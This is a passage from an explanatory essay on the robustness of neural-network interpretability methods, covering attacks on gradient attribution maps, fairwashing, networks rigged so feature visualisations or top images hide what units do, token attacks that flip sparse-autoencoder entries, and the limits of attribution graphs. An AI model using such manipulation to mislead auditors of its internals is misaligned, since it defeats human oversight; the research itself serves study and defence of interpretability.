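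All of these tests use ordinary pictures, and a unit's name can pass them but still be wrong for an attacked picture. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the classifier called it a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the target class. The names therefore offer a plausible explanation of the wrong answer, which is that the network answered "bedroom" because its "bed" units were active. But they leave out what activated those units in a photograph of a ski slope, which was the imperceptible change to its pixels.

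## Can an explanation change while the decision stays the same?

When an attack turned a ski resort into a "bedroom", the units that seemed to explain the answer changed along with the label. An attacker can also leave the label alone and change only the explanation. The usual target is an attribution map, which gives every pixel a score for its importance to the decision. The simplest one is the gradient of the winning logit with respect to the pixels:

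h(x) = ∇ₓ z_c(x)

A pixel's score is then the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel brightens, and most displays show its absolute value.

### A steady value with a changing gradient

A network with a single ReLU can return the larger of two pixel values:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the importance. Moving each pixel by 0.01, to (0.50, 0.51), leaves the output at 0.51 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the second pixel gets all the importance.

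The stability of the map depends on how fast the gradient turns. For a smooth function,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the function's curvature. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its map is the same for every picture, even if a tiny perturbation can flip its label. A ReLU network has all its curvature in kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient map jumps.

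Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, illustrated the role of curvature with a single smooth unit, S = g(w·x). A perturbation δ changes each pixel's score by the fraction

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If δ matches the signs of the weights, w·δ adds up over all the pixels, as in an attack on the label. But the map changes by the same fraction at every pixel, so the whole map gets stronger or weaker while the relative importance of the pixels stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps to a fixed total, so the normalised map of this unit would not change. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also derives the stability of gradient maps from a single unit and has the same limitation. Moving importance from one pixel to another requires at least two terms with different weights, as in max(x₁, x₂).

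### Moving the map without changing the label

In their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the maps of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. They altered each photograph in 300 small steps, within an l-infinity limit of up to 8 brightness levels, to make the map as different as possible, and kept only results with the original label. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the most important region to a cloud above the truck.

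They tested the plain gradient and two alternatives. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference picture to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two pictures. DeepLIFT passes scores back through the layers according to how far each activation differs from its value for a reference picture. All three methods were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the least vulnerable.

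One of their measures was the share of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000. Random changes of plus or minus 8 levels reduced this share to below 30%, and the attacks reduced it much further. This measure exaggerates the effect of noise. The top 1,000 are only 2% of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, and small local shifts in the scores can replace them. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise left the overall shape of the map largely intact. The movement of the map's centre of mass matched people's impression of change better, and the attacks also moved it far more than noise did.

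An attack can also change explanations that consist of training pictures. Influence functions estimate which training pictures most affected the loss on a given picture. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential pictures stayed in the top five after a one-step attack of size 8.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the logit fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They concluded that the fragility of the map and the fragility of the decision can be independent. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this finding mainly rules out a close link between them. It does explain why an attacker can change the map so much without changing the label.

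### Drawing any map at all

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made a picture's map match a target of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered picture, hᵗ the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output in place. Gradient descent on this loss needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. During the search they therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

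softplus_β(t) = ln(1 + e^(βt)) / β

The larger β is, the sharper the bend. They then tested the finished pictures on the original ReLU network.

The experiment altered pictures slightly so that their attribution maps would match target maps taken from other pictures. For example, a picture of a dog could be given the map of a cat. Another picture's map was turned into a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The tests used VGG-16 and six kinds of attribution map, with 100 ImageNet pictures for each kind. The new maps closely resembled their targets as measured by mean squared error, correlation and the structural similarity index, while the pictures stayed close to the originals. The predicted labels did not change, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

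Since the output hardly changes, the altered picture lies almost on the same surface of equal output as the original, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. In the two-pixel example the surface is an L-shaped line with its corner at (0.51, 0.51), where the perpendicular turns by 90 degrees. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

change in the normalised gradient ≤ |λ_max| · d ≤ β · C · d

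where λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, d is the distance travelled along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Like the Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet, this only caps the change. But it suggests a remedy, because a smaller β lowers the cap.

### Smoothing and what it costs

The remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and uses softplus, with a β of about 1, only to compute the map. For manipulated pictures, this recovered maps close to the originals. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps had some effect, but much less than attacks on the unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of noisy copies of a picture, gave similar protection. It needs one pass through the network for each copy, typically 10 to 50, while the softplus method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

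A less obvious problem is that the smoothed map describes a different function from the original network. In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the map is close to (0.5, 0.5) on both sides of the corner, so it is stable and arguably more informative. But at (0.9, 0.1) the map is (0.69, 0.31), even though small changes to the second pixel have no effect on the original network there. SmoothGrad has the same problem, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of an averaged network.

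Whether this makes the map less faithful depends on the size of the changes the map is meant to describe. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work in which averaging made explanations both more stable and more faithful. That can happen if the faithfulness test uses changes large enough to cross several kinks. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses random noise to certify, pixel by pixel, that an attribution map will withstand small changes to the input.

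Another option is to reduce the curvature of the network itself. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), penalising curvature directly during training works but requires much more computation than limiting it indirectly through the learning rate.

### Networks that agree on every picture but not on the map

Someone who controls the network can change its maps without changing any picture. Suppose the two pixels are equal in all real data. Then x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ give identical outputs on every real picture, but their maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version. If the data lie on a smooth surface inside the space of all pictures, a function's values on that surface don't constrain its derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Testing the network's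 outputs on ordinary pictures therefore can't reveal the manipulation.

The three maps are nevertheless correct. If someone brightens only the first pixel, the three functions respond differently, exactly as their gradients predict.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation explains a unit instead of a decision. It starts from a picture of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The procedure resembles the search for an adversarial example, and without precautions it produces similar noise. To prevent this, researchers shift the picture slightly between steps or restrict it to smooth patterns.

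Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these pictures have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They started from Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and wired the units together roughly as follows, where k is a large constant:

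B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic picture, C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because the search that produces a visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Giving every unit in the last layer the visualisation of another unit lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

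A second method needs no detector. Visualisations usually drive a unit's activation far beyond the range that photographs produce, so the researchers added a term that stays at zero until the activation passes that range. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

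These networks were deliberately altered to mislead, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that an auditor who knows the trick could detect it. To look for a similar gap in an unaltered Inception-V1, they compared how the network processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. At every layer they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, scaled so that two photographs of one class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0, so a picture made to excite the "cat" unit produced activations about as unlike those for a cat photograph as a pizza photograph did. The score rose only in the last third.

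Unfamiliar photographs do not have this effect. Even in a dataset with no ImageNet classes, photographs of the same class produced activations much more similar to each other than those of visualisations were to those of photographs, except in the last few layers. But the correlation covers every activation in a layer, including many that hardly affect the unit being explained. The result is therefore good evidence that the network processes visualisations unusually, but weaker evidence that a visualisation shows the wrong cause of the unit's response. The test also covered only ten classes in one network.

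### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose a unit takes one input between 0 and 1, and its activation is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0 and highest, at 1, when the input is 1. One such unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1. Another climbs to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both have the same extremes, but at an input of 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Guessing an activation of 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case error, and that guess requires no visualisation.

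They proved that this holds for neural networks in general, and that knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct guess about whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function changes slowly can help with that guess. The extremes fully determine a linear function of a single input, but not one of several inputs.

These are worst cases, and training may seldom produce them. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people used visualisations to pick which of two photographs excited a unit more, and did better than chance. One photograph always activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly, so the result doesn't show whether people could predict ordinary activations. People's performance may also be linked to curvature. Across 84 units, they did better on those whose gradient turned less in the first steps of the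 search (rank correlation −0.36), but a second measure of linearity, over the whole search, showed no relation. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with real pictures.

### Replacing the top photographs

Explanations that use real photographs can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet to keep its outputs while reducing each unit's response to the ten photographs that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, other images replaced the original top photographs, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A second attack made photographs of goldfish rank at the top for many units at once. A third made the top photographs for 200 units look more balanced between men and women,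 while the network's decisions stayed about as biased as before.

Unlike unit A in the donut network, these units had changed. After the first attack, the average rank correlation between a unit's old and new orderings of photographs was only 0.53, so the new top photographs were partly due to changes in the units' behaviour. The goldfish attack is more troubling because it preserved more of the ordering (0.65) and still hid what the units did. It also barely changed the units' synthetic visualisations. One unit's visualisation seemed to show cats, while most of its top photographs showed goldfish.

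Comparing the two kinds of picture would expose that attack, but not every later one. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack on a ResNet-50 that changed both kinds without reducing accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports better results with another method, which made visualisations of the "wolf spider" output unit more like a Dalmatian.

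### Is the map wrong, or is the network unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues gave the main reply to their own result, which is that the gradient maps from before and after the attack can both be right, because each measures the network's sensitivity at a different picture. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) likewise notes that a faithful explanation of a model with steep changes will look unstable.

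We can check each map by changing the pixels and comparing the output with what the map predicts. At (0.51, 0.50), lowering the first pixel by 0.005 lowers max(x₁, x₂) by 0.005, while lowering the second has no effect. At (0.50, 0.51), the pixels' roles are reversed. Both maps predict these results correctly, so the instability comes from the function.

A faulty method fails such a check, or changes its map when the function has not changed. Dombrowski and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that added a constant to every picture and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's answers stayed the same, but some methods produced different maps. One common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, so its scores can change when the input is shifted. If the output is x₁ and x₁ is 0.2, the score is 0.2. After 1 is added to the input and the bias cancels it, the output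 is still 0.2, but the score is 1.2.

A stable explanation method isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a 2018 finding that one popular method, guided backpropagation, works much like an edge detector regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers can detect this problem by giving the network random weights, because a map that depends on the network should then change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers reach faithful ones. This is plausible for methods that have already passed such tests.

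Several groups have tried to build the distinction into the measurement. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the internal activations or the output. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, compare only pictures that are close together and have nearly the same winning logit, so as to measure the weakness of the method separately from that of the network. They point out that mild noise can change the label as well as the map. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half the copies when noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added.

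But two inputs can have the same logit and different gradients. The two inputs to max(x₁, x₂) give exactly the same output, and the pictures that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated give nearly the same output as the originals. This measure would treat both cases as failures of the gradient method, even where the method correctly shows a kink in the network.

The choice of method also affects which network looks stable. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's maps for the same pictures before and after fine-tuning, which changed the weights. They used 2,430 pictures that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) between the regions highlighted before and after. Both methods combine a late layer's activations with gradients, but LayerCAM weights each position separately.

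| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The first two networks swap places, but ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so the reversal is less complete than the paper claims. Large highlighted regions also raise the overlap score. Two maps that each highlight 80% of a picture must have an IoU of at least 0.6, wherever those regions lie. The result is still a good reason not to call a network's explanations stable after testing only one method.

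Even a correct gradient map can mislead a reader about larger changes. At (0.51, 0.50), the map gives the second pixel no importance. But setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output only to 0.50, because the output then equals the second pixel's value. The output falls to zero only if both pixels do. So for the truck whose map moved to the cloud, one would have to check more than the gradient, by covering the cloud and the truck in turn to see which lowers the "trailer truck" logit more. Covering part of a picture creates an unusual picture, so it is worth trying several kinds of filling.

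How stable an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) distinguishes explaining the model alone from explaining the model together with the phenomenon it predicts. An engineer looking for weaknesses in a classifier needs to see which pixels make its output unstable. A doctor who uses the explanation to decide where to take a biopsy needs it to highlight the same area in two nearly identical scans, and a faithful explanation of an unstable network cannot provide that consistency.

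## Do learned feature dictionaries explain decisions more reliably than units?

Even when superposition gives most units several meanings, each property can have its own direction, so an explanation could use directions instead of units. Finding these directions is difficult because nobody knows in advance which ones a network uses. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used to count active directions in ResNet18. Most tests of explanations based on sparse autoencoders were done on language models.

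### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder computes one number for each entry in a large dictionary and rebuilds the layer's activations h from those numbers:

z = φ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Column i of W_d is the direction of entry i, and zᵢ is that entry's strength. Researchers usually call the entries "features" or "latents". The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has units, but φ sets most of the strengths to zero. φ may be a ReLU, a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths, or a rule that removes every strength below a learned threshold.

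Training needs no labels. Researchers record the layer's activations on a large amount of text and adjust the autoencoder's weights to make this sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active entries, whose directions have a fixed length of 1. The penalty is unnecessary if a rule keeps only the k largest strengths.

For the earlier network with unit 1 = cat − ship and unit 2 = dog − truck, a good dictionary has entries for cat (1, 0), ship (−1, 0), dog (0, 1) and truck (0, −1). A cat of strength 0.7 gives the activations (0.7, 0) and activates only the "cat" entry. With λ = 0.1, the sum above is smallest when that entry has strength 0.65, so the penalty causes an error of 0.05. But no dictionary can recover information the layer has lost. For example, a faint cat alone can produce the same activations as a clear cat beside an almost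 equally clear ship.

To name an entry, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. As with units, the strongest examples reveal little about the weaker ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked at examples across the whole range of activation strengths, but they still made mistakes. They thought one entry represented "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because they could test the entry on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every possible input for an entry about, say, refusing a request.

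### Are the entries better than units?

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used automatic tests of how well a name fits the entry or unit it describes to compare dictionary entries with the model's own units, ignoring the units' weak activations. The entries scored substantially higher.

However, a high average score is weak evidence about what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in many settings, autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights scored about as well as those fitted to trained models. A larger dictionary isn't always better either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the entries of image autoencoders to attributes that people had labelled, then changed those attributes.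 The entries sometimes followed the changes less well when the dictionary was larger.

Units are part of the network, but dictionary entries come from a second round of training and can differ from run to run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of entries reappeared when autoencoders with 64 active entries per input were trained again from different random weights. The share was 56% with 128 active entries and almost zero with 256. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the entries that reappear are active more often and are easier to name.

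Conclusions about a network can hold across dictionaries even when the dictionaries' entries differ. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders that learned different dictionaries for the same classifier. The researchers weakened the main entry for each class and measured how much accuracy fell. Some classes were more sensitive than others, and these differences persisted across the ten dictionaries. A finding that several dictionaries support is therefore safer to rely on than a single entry from one of them.

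### From entries to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of one layer but not how the network computes the next. A transcoder fills this gap by imitating a feed-forward block. It takes the block's input and predicts the block's output through a few active entries. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

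ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_d^(k→ℓ) z_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here z_k holds the strengths of the entries that read from layer k, and W_d^(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder had 10 million entries for the research model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 235 active per token.

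They then built an attribution graph for each prompt they wanted to explain. They ran the original model and kept its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. At every layer, they replaced the feed-forward output y_ℓ with the prediction ŷ_ℓ plus an error term, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ. With everything else fixed, the total entering an entry is a plain sum of contributions from earlier entries, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. The arrow from entry s to entry t has the weight

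A = z_s · w

where w is the effect on t's total of raising s by 1. If an entry's total is 10, for example, and 2 of it comes from error terms, the named entries and tokens explain 80% of it. No arrows lead into an error term, so tracing the cause further back stops there.

A full graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues usually kept about a tenth of the nodes, which reduced the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. They also grouped similar entries by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph's arrows lead from entries for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries that promote the first letter of each word.

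Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information attention moves between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the "B" in the prompt, but it doesn't show how the model recognised B as the correct option.

### Changing one token

Dictionary entries would be a poor basis for explanations if a trivial change to the input changed which ones were active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on three open language models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000 to 131,000 entries. For each model and autoencoder, they took 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless question, from each of four collections. They added a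 short phrase after each text that prompted the model to say what the text was about, and recorded which entries were active at the last token.

The attack could replace one token or append one. It used gradients to find 300 promising tokens for a position, then tried 100 or 200 candidates per round for 10 to 30 rounds, keeping the best each time. The researchers attacked every position separately and averaged the results, so an attacker who picks the best position would do better than this average.

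In one test, the goal of the attack was to change as many active entries as possible, and only about 20% to 30% of the most active entries stayed the same. In another, the goal was to make a text's active entries match those of an unrelated text, and the attack nearly doubled the share that the two texts had in common. For example, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request about insider trading raised the request's overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%.

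The attack could also switch single entries on or off. It succeeded for more than 60% of those selected, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed only at switching on the entries with the lowest values for a text, many of which may never become active for any input. One entry in Gemma2-9B responds to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and hurled a radio, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched the entry off at "hurled".

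Li and colleagues argue that the attacks changed the model itself less than they changed the list of entries. They trained linear probes, each a single weighted sum of the model's activations, to detect one property of a text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The model's own summaries of the altered texts also seldom mentioned the new token.

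This is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe for harmfulness can stay correct while the activations change greatly in other respects, and the researchers did not compare the model's output probabilities. The inserted tokens also have meaning, so a faithful dictionary should respond to "Mesozoic" somehow. The experiment shows that the list of active entries can change almost completely while a probe can still detect a broad property. It is still unclear how much of that change comes from the dictionary and how much from the model, as it is for gradient maps.

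Ordinary rewording is less harmful. When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the most active entries stayed the same, and none of the selected entries switched on or off. Part of the loss may come from the overlap measure, which counts a barely active entry as much as a strong one, because entries near their threshold can easily drop out. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) tested another kind of rewording, using different character strings for the same molecule. Entries for atoms, bonds and their immediate neighbours were robust, but stability varied more in deeper layers.

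Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, later found that passing a language model's activations through an autoencoder made the model harder to attack. That doesn't show whether the dictionary entries stay stable. Li and colleagues did not run their attack on single units, so their results don't show whether entries are more or less stable than units.

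### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary could have stable, well-named entries and still leave out much of what the network uses. To check this, researchers replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual scores, on which 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer damages the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's loss is 3.3 normally, 3.6 with the reconstruction and 10.8 with the activations set to zero. The score is (10.8 − 3.6) / (10.8 − 3.3) = 0.96, but the extra loss of 0.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token 26% less probability than it normally would.

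A stricter test compares a dictionary's reconstruction error with a random change of the same size. In early tests on GPT-2 small, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random change did, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gap remained when the researchers replaced the activations of only one token.

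This comparison depends on the type of random change, though. Noise spread evenly over all directions falls mostly where the activations hardly vary and the model may hardly respond. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random changes based on how real activations vary, and errors from ordinary autoencoders had about the same effect as these changes. So the errors do more damage than expected from their length alone, but no more than is usual for changes in the directions that the model uses.

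*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded when the output changed fastest. The fastest change came at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or a reconstruction of one, and at about step 52 when the target was random. By this test, reconstructions behave much more like real activations than like random ones.

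The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the original activations. Larger autoencoders do poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. So researchers can't assume that errors from many layers or tokens will cancel out as random errors do.

### An invented example with twelve layers

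Suppose a model has 12 layers, and replacing each layer's activations with their reconstruction adds an error vector 5% as long as the original (both numbers are invented). The total error at the output depends on whether later layers enlarge these errors and whether the errors point in the same direction when they reach the output.

| How the errors combine | Calculation | Total error |
|---|---|---|
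| Independent, not enlarged | 5% × √12 | 17% |
| Aligned, not enlarged | 5% × 12 | 60% |
| Independent, enlarged 1.2 times per layer | 5% × √(1 + 1.2² + … + 1.2²²) | 67% |
| Aligned, enlarged 1.2 times per layer | 5% × (1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2¹¹) | 198% |

The same 5% error per layer can therefore leave a usable approximation or an error twice as large as the signal. The rounding errors Tarawneh measured hardly grew from layer to layer in plain networks. But those errors were independent, while dictionary errors vary with the input and could partly align.

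Real errors are often larger than 5%. Cross-layer transcoders trained with the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the feed-forward block outputs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Variance is a squared quantity, so when 20% to 30% of it is unexplained, the length of the error is typically about 45% to 55% of the length of the variation the transcoder should reproduce. Feed-forward outputs are only part of the residual stream, so these figures don't fit directly into the table.

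### How well do replacement models reproduce the output?

The direct test is to replace every feed-forward block with the transcoder's predictions and add no error terms, because error terms would make agreement with the original model automatic. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement is probably higher on easier text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts about memory tasks. That rate may not hold on varied text, and it is informative only if the replacement ran without error terms.

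An attribution graph always reproduces the original output because its error terms make up whatever the dictionary entries miss, so a better test is how much influence passes through the entries. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores for graphs with grouped entries. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows through the groups. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from the groups, weighted by the node's importance. Ameisen and colleagues use similar scores and count error terms as unexplained.

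The replacement score is stricter than completeness because the unexplained share grows with every step. If 80% of the input to each node comes from dictionary entries, 64% is explained after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths by combining repeated steps. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders for each layer had similar completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

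Circuits small enough to read may explain only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method that links the entries of sparse autoencoders. The circuits that its inventors interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable features depended on information that the autoencoders had not captured.

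Error terms can also make up most of a graph when the input is unusual. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask it for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs may therefore be least informative for deliberately altered inputs, where someone studying fragile decisions needs them most.

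### Do interventions come out as predicted?

Defenders of dictionaries reply that an explanation can be incomplete and still identify real causes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the strengths of a group of entries in the original model and compared the effects with those predicted from the graph. They usually reversed the strengths instead of setting them to zero, and kept the attention patterns fixed.

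Many predictions were correct. In the "DAG" example, reversing the entries for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes words beginning with "DA". In another example, the 18-layer model outputs "basketball" as Michael Jordan's sport, and the graph shows one path to that answer from "Michael Jordan" and another from "sport". Suppressing the group on either path greatly reduced support for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

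Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path for the sum's last digit and another for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the entries for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the entries for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem real, but the graph doesn't predict every answer.

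A broader test took pairs of entries and compared the graph's influence score for each pair with how much removing the earlier entry changed the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph puts the effects in roughly the right order. The case studies are a more lenient test because the researchers changed whole groups of entries at once and usually chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

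Successful interventions support the claim that, on a particular prompt, one group of directions contributes to the answer, partly through a later group. They don't establish that the group's name covers everything its entries respond to. For example, one entry in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They also don't establish that the graph is complete, since the error terms may carry other causes. Removing the bed unit in the scene classifier supported the same kind of claim, so the advantage of a dictionary is that it provides more precise targets for intervention.

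A transcoder can match a network's outputs perfectly while computing them differently, so claims about the steps between input and answer need separate evidence. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that checks whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 cases without activating any second-layer entries, because its first-layer entries had learned the final answers as a lookup table. A graph based on this transcoder suggests that the comparisons don't cause the answer, but blocking their path to the second layer breaks the real network.

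The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. If an entry writes to one layer with length 1, writing to a second layer with the same length raises the length of its combined output only to √2 (about 1.41). Using a second entry instead would raise the total length to 2. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active entries in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had about the same number in each layer. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows GPT-2's true steps. Commenting on the work, one reader asked whether the transcoder's route matters if its output is right on every input, and another suggested testing it on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on.

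Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole graph with the original model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded across layers, especially in the size of the effects, which larger dictionaries matched less well. A link between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a chain through many layers, and the overall effect of a chain needs to be tested with a separate intervention.

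## Does training for robustness make a network easier to interpret?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that producing explanations people can understand requires changing how networks learn. Training for robustness is an obvious way to try this. A network that stops relying on patterns people can't see should become harder to fool, and might also become easier to interpret.

### Training on the worst case

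Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training adds a search for the worst perturbation inside that problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For each batch of pictures, PGD first perturbs every picture to raise the loss as much as it can. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The old perturbations are no longer the worst for the new weights, so PGD searches for new ones with the next batch.

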